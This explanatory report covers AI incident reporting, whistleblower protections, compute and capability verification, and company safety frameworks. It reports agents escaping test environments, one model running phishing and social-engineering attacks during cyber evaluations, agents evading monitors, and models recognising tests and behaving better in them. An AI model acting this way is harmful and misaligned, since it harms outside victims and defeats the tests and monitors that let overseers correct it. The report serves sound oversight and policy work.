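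A TechRadar contributor counted roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, and by his own tally the number was probably above 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in the problem looking large, but even the lower figure is far more than SB 53's definition seems likely to capture.

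### Australia's review and planned law

Australia's government ordered a rapid review of the incident. The review was to examine whether existing laws and arrangements for sharing information were fit for an AI-driven cyber incident, according to the *Terms of Reference* that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published on 24 September. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it did not release the findings.

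Three of the recommendations bear directly on reporting:

- **Recommendation 3:** The government should consider mandatory, time-bound reporting on AI safety, covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, among other things.
- **Recommendation 4:** It should explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protections for developers that disclose them.
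- **Recommendation 8:** It should consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the wording that Bot Mutiny quotes recommends only that the government consider it. Accepting that recommendation commits the government to very little, so the plan it announced the same day is stronger evidence of its intentions.

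Under that plan, legislation would require frontier AI companies operating in Australia to notify the government quickly of incidents. They would also have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation of their models and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties" and draw on the technical expertise of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

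Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government has not yet said which companies the law will cover, what counts as an incident or what "rapidly" means. SB 53 failed on those details in July. Recommendation 3 is a better starting point in one respect, since misaligned behaviour need not injure anyone, but it could be far too broad. Models constantly disregard instructions in small ways, and a duty to report every case would overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. A workable definition might cover any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems, any theft of weights, and any successful evasion of the developer's monitoring, whether or not harm followed.

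The recommendations are also in tension with each other. A company that reports an incident promptly could give prosecutors their first evidence for a "failure to prevent" case, so its lawyers might advise it to investigate slowly and write down as little as possible. The legal protections in recommendation 4 are meant to prevent this, and aviation has used such protections the longest.

### What pilots tell NASA

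In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting reports of such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System still works this way, and the FAA pays most of the cost.

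A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA a report describing what happened. Analysts there read it, may call the reporter for details, and alert the FAA or others if the hazard is urgent. They then remove anything that could identify the reporter before adding the report to a public database. The reporter gets back the part of the form with their name on it, stamped with the date as proof of filing.

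Reporters get two kinds of protection. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes altogether. The FAA also waives the fine or licence suspension for a violation it learns about in some other way, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence
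- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it

The FAA can still put the violation on the person's record. The phrase "should have known" is worth copying into AI law, because it would stop a developer from gaining time by not checking its logs.

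NASA has received roughly 100,000 reports a year recently. Nobody can convert that count into a rate of accidents, or even of near misses, because it depends on both the number of events and the share that people report, and neither is known separately. Suppose AI developers have 400 near misses one year and report 10% of them, or 40. The next year, a new law protects reporters, near misses fall to 200, and developers report 60%, or 120. Reports triple even though near misses halve, and the regulator might wrongly conclude that the danger has tripled too.

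Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of flights or the hours agents work, which the reports don't supply. The people who report are not a random sample either, since someone who fears a penalty has more reason to file. NASA does not independently verify most accounts. The database can show that a hazard exists and how it arises, and the number of reports on it gives a rough minimum for how often it occurs. Because of these limits, the reports alone cannot show how many accidents the system has prevented, although few people in aviation doubt that it helps.

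### Protecting the report or the company

Several governments are now interested in a version of this for AI. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) notes that the UK government will look at how to identify and report near misses. The case for reporting them is strong because developers see many failures that hurt nobody, and a regulator that hears about an agent looking for a way out of one company's test environment can warn other companies before an agent escapes.

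The aviation bargain doesn't fully carry over to AI. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die from it, so she has a strong reason to want it fixed, whereas the harm from a hazard an AI developer ignores may fall mostly on other people. Anonymity is also harder to keep among a handful of frontier developers than among hundreds of thousands of pilots.

The condition that a violation be inadvertent would also be far too generous, because no developer intends its agent to break into a health portal. Such a waiver could excuse nearly every incident of this kind, including one that happened because the company had saved money on monitoring.

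Australia's existing "limited use" protections offer a narrower model. They restrict how the authorities can use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident, but do not excuse what the company did. A regulator could still use the victim's logs, a whistleblower's account or its own investigation to penalise a developer. Piper Alderman reports that a parliamentary committee, in its letter of 12 October, recommended extending these protections to disclosures by frontier AI companies, though the government's announcement did not mention them.

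This is probably the right form of protection, with two limits. It should cover only events that the developer contained; reporting should be compulsory for events that reached outsiders, with a copy of the report sent to the victim. The developer should also lose the protection if it reports late. OpenAI's notice to Australia would have met a ten-day limit only if the company had discovered the breach on August 31.

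Protecting reports would still reduce accountability a little, since a prosecutor might have to drop a case that the company's own report would have proved. But without protection, the company might never have written the report, and the prosecutor would have had no case anyway. The risk that companies will label serious breaches as near misses is harder to address, and a regulator can only catch this if someone else, often an employee, knows what happened.

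### Employees who go to the authorities

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

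A developer may not punish a covered employee for such a disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to her dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter. From January 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised information each year about the reports the state receives.

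*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. An early version covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk, as well as employees. The final definition excludes those contractors and advisers, along with employees who don't work on risk. A network engineer may be the first to notice a model's weights being transferred out of the company, and an outside tester may be the first to see an agent evade its monitor, but neither is clearly a covered employee.

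California's general labour law still protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, so "illusion" is too strong a word for the protection that remains. The network engineer could rely on that law if her employer had lied in its transparency report. She would have more trouble if the danger involved no clear violation of the law. SB 53 did not require a report in the Hugging Face case, so she would have had to argue that the attack violated some other law, such as the ban on computer intrusion, which normally requires intent.

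Morrison Foerster note that New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections. However, New York's general labour law already covers former employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. As the laws are written, a contractor at a frontier developer may be safer reporting a danger in New York than in California. The Illinois Act has its own protections for covered employees and, like California's, requires large developers to set up anonymous reporting channels.

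In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group, including employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has expressly applied to breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and the Commission has an online tool for reporting confidentially to its AI Office. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if an official report would expose them to retaliation or achieve nothing. SB 53 does not give covered employees this protection if they talk to a journalist.

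The directive covers a narrower range of disclosures. People need reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has broken EU law or is very likely to, so a grave danger that breaches no rule may not qualify. An engineer in San Francisco can use the Commission's tool, but if her employer in California dismisses her, a European court may be unable to get her job back.

These laws also deal poorly with harm in a third country. An OpenAI employee who learned about the Medicare breach in August might have wanted to warn Australia, but SB 53's list of recipients includes no foreign government. She could have told her manager, but SB 53 would probably not have protected her even for that, because a small leak of health statistics was hardly a catastrophic risk.

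## How regulators can check that disclosures are true

A regulator can't count on a whistleblower coming forward, so it needs its own ways to find out whether a developer's disclosures are true. The two claims most worth checking are how much compute a training run used and what the resulting model can do. Checking compute is largely a matter of accounting, because chips, hours and electricity all leave records, and a false figure would have to match all of them to go undetected. Capability is harder to check because when a model fails a test, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have known how to draw it out.

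California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it gives no state agency a right to inspect a computing cluster or test a model. The attorney general can subpoena documents but usually has a reason to do so only after something has gone wrong.

### Checking a declared compute figure

Suppose a company declares that a training run used 8 × 10^25 operations, just under the American states' threshold of 10^26. An inspector can test the figure in five steps:

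1. Count the chips. Purchase records or cloud invoices show that the run had 40,000 Nvidia H100s.
2. Find the running time. The software that assigns work to the chips logged 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds.
3. Multiply the two by the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The cluster could have done at most 3.08 × 10^26 operations.
4. Divide the declared figure by that maximum. The company is claiming a utilisation of 26%.
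5. Decide whether 26% is believable.

The European Commission's example assumed 50% utilisation, which would put the run at 1.54 × 10^26. Any utilisation above about 33% would put it over the threshold, so the argument is about what the utilisation was.

A low figure does not prove that the company is lying, because chips break down and may sit idle during reinforcement learning while an agent waits for a software tool. The training logs can help regulators check the reported total. If the model has 200 billion active parameters, the formula C = 6ND converts a reported 8 × 10^25 operations into about 67 trillion tokens, or 8.6 million tokens a second for 90 days. If the logs show 12 million a second, the true total is 1.12 × 10^26 operations.

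The company's own software writes those logs, so the inspector needs other evidence too. She can count the parameters in the weights file, compare the logs with the electricity bills, and rerun a short stretch of training from one checkpoint to see whether it leads to the next. A dishonest company could forge any one of these records, but would struggle to make them all agree. The inspector also needs to know which number format the run used, because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers used for the 989 trillion figure.

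At least one outside group has seen data of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it had access to information on training and compute. METR was studying why Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check this conclusion themselves, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

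### Finding undeclared chips

The calculation covers only the chips that the inspector knows about. If the company had another 20,000 H100s in a second data centre, running at 40% utilisation for the same 90 days, they would add 6.2 × 10^25 operations to the 8 × 10^25 it reported, putting the true total well over the threshold. A check on compute therefore has to include a search for undisclosed hardware.

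Cloud providers already keep useful billing records, so they know how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected. They can often guess what the chips were doing, since a training run keeps thousands of them busy for weeks, while demand from a chatbot's users rises and falls through the day. But a provider usually can't see the customer's data or code, and a regulator needs legal authority to get the records. Some providers are also unreliable sources because they have conflicts of interest. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in developers that rent theirs.

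A know-your-customer rule would require cloud companies to use these private records to alert regulators. Banks already have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that were training large models with potential for cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the Biden order a year later. The proposed rule covered only foreign customers, so it would not have given regulators any information about American developers.

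California's vetoed SB 1047 would have filled that gap. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about their business purpose, and keep records for the attorney general. SB 53 has no equivalent. Any future rule would also need one office to collect the reports, because a customer could otherwise split a very large training run across four providers, renting 15,000 chips from each, without any of them noticing.

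Other proposals would build the check into the chips. Yonadav Shavit set out a well-known version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. This short code changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, ask the developer to match each one to a declared run, and repeat part of the training to confirm the match.

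Sampling makes this more practical than it sounds. If 1% of a company's chips worked on a hidden run, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The sample need not grow much with the size of the cluster, so inspectors could check a cluster of 100,000 chips almost as easily as one of 10,000. The calculation assumes that every chip used in the hidden run kept a fingerprint and that the inspectors had a complete list of chips, so the scheme still depends on tracking sales. The full scheme is still a proposal, but Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already produce a signed statement about their own firmware, which would be a useful component.

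### Documents and interviews

An agency that wants to know what a model can do may start with the developer's own files. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand them since 2 August 2026. *AI Round-Up*, a law firm's monthly summary, reports that the office sent formal requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 24 August (Wright, 2026). The office asked how each company tests its models for cybersecurity risks, stops them from taking unsanctioned actions, and responds when one breaks containment. The requests came a month after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments.

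A company can't lawfully refuse such a request, and the Commission can fine one that does. But the company still chooses how to word its answers, and the regulator has to know which documents to ask for. Financial Express reports that regulators can also interview employees during an investigation. Interviews are often a better way to learn that a document exists, or that engineers ignore the procedure it describes.

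METR's work at Anthropic is a good example of what reviewers can learn by reading private files closely. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the company's indicators.

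In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By this account, Anthropic's public statement, though not false, was much more reassuring than the evidence behind it. An agency that checked only whether the statement was literally true would have missed this.

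### Testing by governments

Files record what the developer tested. To learn what it didn't test, a government has to examine the model itself.

In the United States, checking developers' disclosures is the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This is fairly deep access, because a tester using the public version can't always tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. But the announcement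 mentions no minimum testing period, and a developer can decline to take part.

A second American arrangement began on 2 June with the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmarking process. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, so a company that offers only three days still complies. The section of the order that sets up this framework cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement.

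The administration finished the framework around its August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Wright adds that it exempts open-weight models for now, although officials indicated this might change once such models reach the frontier.

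It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules of the scheme, such as how long the government gets and what happens if it finds a problem. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that taking part may become close to compulsory, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. This may be true of a company that wants government contracts, but nobody outside the scheme can tell which companies have declined.

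The UK's AISI also works under voluntary agreements. Its access can be deep, as it was with GPT-6 Astra, but it negotiates the timing with each company, and a company can refuse, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

AISI has also learned that testing can be dangerous. Wright reports that in cyber evaluations between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, it created fake identities, sent targeted phishing emails and tried to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code for an open-source project. AISI's security team noticed the traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour. An agency that plans to test such models needs to be able to contain them, which is expensive for a small state office.

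The EU has the strongest legal right to examine models, ahead of CAISI and AISI. If documents don't show whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Act lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It sets the deadline and can fine a developer that refuses. In its requests of 24 August, however, the Commission asked only for information. It has not yet examined a frontier model, so its first attempt may be slow.

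### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a good test of a finished model reveals little about what happened during training or inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo tests models for deception and hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about Hugging Face is hard to dispute.

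On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has so far done more to keep its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but that they had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public.

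Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. This arrangement may help Anthropic improve its work, but a regulator should give it little weight as verification.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the terms and concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, assessing whether models could covertly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to the run's checkpoints and monitoring records. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's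 researchers.

These groups are credible and have real access, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Investigators want to hear from engineers who contradict the official account, but under this rule their evidence may never reach the public.

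The companies' control over access matters at least as much as their control over publication. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they spent six days there over three trips, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to their original schedule, they would have written their report without those transcripts.

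The two nonprofits stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. To their credit, they also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their drafting, editing and redactions. This suggests that evaluators who depend on invitations will tend to soften their reports, even if the company never asks for a change.

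In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators. The White House accord of 29 September does not change this, because its signatories will hire the external auditor themselves. They agreed to do so by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A law could instead let the regulator appoint the evaluators, charge the developer for them and guarantee them entry. The EU's power to appoint experts comes closest to this.

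| Check | Depth of access | Time allowed | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU information request | Documents and written answers | The Commission sets a deadline | No, on pain of a fine |
| EU model evaluation | The model, and source code if needed | The Commission sets the terms | No, on pain of a fine |
| CAISI agreements | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | No minimum announced | Yes |
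| White House framework | Unreleased models with advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Yes |
| UK AISI | Unreleased models, sometimes without standard safeguards | By agreement with the company | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Continuing since October 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI's assessors | Selected checkpoints, data and monitoring records | Four months for Apollo | Yes |

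### Why a test can mislead

Tests can give the wrong result even when testers have deep access and plenty of time. If a model fails a test, that shows only that these testers, using these methods, didn't get it to succeed. A tester who had given GPT-6 Astra only a day would have missed its first browser attack. Testers may also give a model poor instructions or leave out a tool that an attacker would supply. Success is better evidence of what a model can do, unless the model memorised the answer.

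Testers who have only brief access can easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing it in 122 runs, the number in AISI's July tests, is about 11% (1 − 0.999^122). Testers would need roughly 3,000 runs without seeing the behaviour to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, and a popular agent might carry out more tasks than that in a minute.

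The tested version may also differ from the one that customers get. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside testers both early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model. Testers need both, because early versions leave time to find problems and only the final one resembles the product. A regulator could compare a fingerprint of the weights it tested with a fingerprint of the weights on the company's servers. This would not detect changes to the filters and instructions around the model, which can alter its behaviour a good deal.

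The most awkward problem is that models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Test tasks tend to be neater than real work, with invented company names and an easy opportunity to misbehave. A model that has learned to behave well in such settings may behave differently elsewhere, even if nobody intended it to.

Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would assign the higher likelihood to the actual test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Much stronger models have appeared since May 2025, so the 83% figure is more useful as evidence that the ability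 exists than as an estimate for the models of late 2026. It also doesn't show that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the effect on the results can be large. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it misbehave in only 2% of tests, and they can't correct that figure without knowing how many tests it recognised. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because an agent that treats its targets as imaginary may attack them more readily. AISI's caution about Astra's simulated attacks allows for this possibility.

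### How engineers caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen deliberately built this behaviour into its diesel cars. American regulators measured the emissions of new cars in a laboratory, where the wheels turned on rollers and the car followed a fixed schedule of speeds, and Volkswagen's diesels passed this test.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. The group expected the models sold in the United States to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The engineers attached portable equipment to the exhausts and drove the cars, one of them from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both still passed laboratory tests on rollers. A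 BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

The engineers had not set out to find cheating, and their results, published in May 2014, did not prove it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars to update their software. California's Air Resources Board tested the updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. Regulators then made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

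The test was easy to recognise because it was always the same. The engineers exposed the difference by measuring the same cars in the laboratory and on the road. AI testers can copy part of this method after a release by buying an ordinary account, without telling the company who they are, and comparing their results with the ones it published. An agency can also make its tests harder to recognise by changing them often and building them from real tasks.

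Outsiders cannot buy access to an unreleased model, and an ordinary account reaches only the version with safeguards. For a model in internal use, the best substitute for testing it in real use is the record of what its agents have done at work. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI includes the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and Apollo would find any evidence to the contrary in those records. Developers and evaluators should both want to compare such claims with the records more than they want another set of laboratory scores.

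The Volkswagen investigation was also slow. Sixteen months passed between the road results and the admission, whereas OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. Volkswagen finally made the admission because California and the federal government had the power to keep next year's cars off the market, and no American agency has that power over a frontier model.

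## How compliance with safety standards is judged

American regulators could call Volkswagen's diesels illegal because the cars exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. No law sets a comparable limit for a frontier model. The legal standard for judging a developer may instead be a precise instruction, a broad aim, or a document that the developer wrote about itself.

### Rules, principles and company frameworks

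A rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, requires or forbids a specific behaviour. A principle states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and lets the people it applies to decide how to achieve it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two for frontier AI. A rule might require developers to follow a named protocol when they test for dangerous capabilities, while a principle might require only that their systems be safe and secure.

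Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to companies what is required of them. But whoever writes a rule must already know which behaviour reduces the risk, and a company can follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Principles stay useful for longer and require companies, which have most of the expertise, to find a good method themselves. But under principles, the regulator has to argue each case on its facts, and a company willing to take large risks will interpret the principle loosely.

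To choose between rules and principles, Schuett and colleagues ask how well the risk is understood, whether a specific behaviour would clearly reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely the companies' incentives match the public interest. For frontier AI, the answers conflict. Principles are better suited to poorly understood risks and immature safety methods, but companies that profit from releasing models quickly need either firm rules or close supervision. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building regulators' expertise. Requirements should probably become more specific over time.

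How specific a rule should be also varies by requirement. Reporting duties can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. Rules for capability evaluations should stay abstract for now, because the best way to draw out a model's abilities differs between models and keeps changing.

American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles. The shift began in the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. But nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than AI developers.

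California, New York and Illinois have chosen a hybrid approach in which each company writes its own safety framework and must by law follow it. The company decides whether its framework contains rules as precise as a statute's or principles as loose as "appropriate safeguards". This makes good use of the companies' knowledge. However, Schuett and colleagues paired flexibility with close outside oversight, and the states have mostly adopted the flexibility first. Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

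### One engineer and a copy of the weights

Schuett and colleagues place securing model weights somewhere in the middle of the range between rules and principles. Good security depends on technical details, and nobody is sure which AI-specific attacks would work. But national security experts know a great deal about stopping skilled thieves, and specialists have already written fairly prescriptive guidance.

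Suppose an engineer downloads the complete weights of an unreleased model. She uses a password and a code from her phone, and the system logs the transfer, but no colleague approves it. The rule and the principle in the table below are invented. The third version paraphrases OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company has designated as its framework under California's SB 53.

| Version | What it requires | What an assessor could conclude |
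|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | Two authorised employees must approve every transfer of unreleased weights | This is a breach, because the log shows only one name |
| Broad principle | The developer must protect weights in proportion to the harm their theft could cause | This is probably a breach if the model is dangerous, though another assessor might disagree |
| Company framework | Encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls, with approval by several people given as an example | This is probably not a breach, because the company had access controls |

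The rule gives the clearest answer, but it would not cover two engineers working together, or a thief who copied the weights from the memory of a server running the model. An assessor applying the principle could consider both threats.

OpenAI's framework doesn't specify what kind of thief its encryption and monitoring should stop, so an assessor can confirm that they exist but not whether they are good enough. A foreign intelligence service may get past defences that would stop a criminal gang. The framework also says that the company "may" monitor and log the granting of access to model parameters, so an assessor who found no logs could not call that a breach. OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish its defences in detail, but it could give a regulator a more detailed account of them in confidence, much as signatories of the EU's Code of Practice do with their frameworks.

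### Promises that bend

In August 2025, xAI's framework set a precise limit, barring the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies and often accuses the companies of breaking them.

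xAI faced no legal consequences because SB 53 wasn't yet in force. But outsiders could easily spot the problem because the framework contained a number. A lawyer who had seen this would advise the next company to leave numbers out. Making self-written promises enforceable therefore has the side effect of penalising the companies that make the clearest ones.

When a commitment is worded more vaguely, the company is left to judge its own compliance. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first replied that the existing ones still applied, then said that it had run more and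 that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. The additional evaluations may have shown this, but Google decided both what counted as material and whether the results were good enough.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

In Gallagher's judgement, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be the strictest of these frameworks. It consisted largely of if-then commitments, under which the company would put a certain safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause development if Anthropic couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

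Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

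Karnofsky's argument deserves some weight. If a bad test result would halt one company while its rivals carried on, the people interpreting that result would have a strong incentive to find it inconclusive. A weaker promise might therefore lead them to judge results more honestly. But outsiders can no longer rely on Anthropic to stop when it reports a dangerous capability.

California and New York require a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Illinois will require the same from 2028. None of these laws requires that the justification be good or that a regulator accept it, so a developer could comply by writing that its competitors are moving faster.

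The duty to justify changes may not have applied to Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. The detailed promises stayed in the scaling policy, which is voluntary. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what it calls baseline legal requirements, while its older Preparedness Framework covers its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

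Lawmakers could require that any change loosening a company's framework take effect only 90 days after publication. This would prevent the worst case, in which a company rewrites a rule in order to release a model that is about to break it. Companies could still correct real mistakes, and changes that tightened the framework could take effect at once. The delay would have to cover every safety policy that a company publishes, or companies would move the promises that matter to another document.

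### The allegations against OpenAI

In 2026, The Midas Project twice publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI denies both accusations, and no regulator or court is known to have upheld either.

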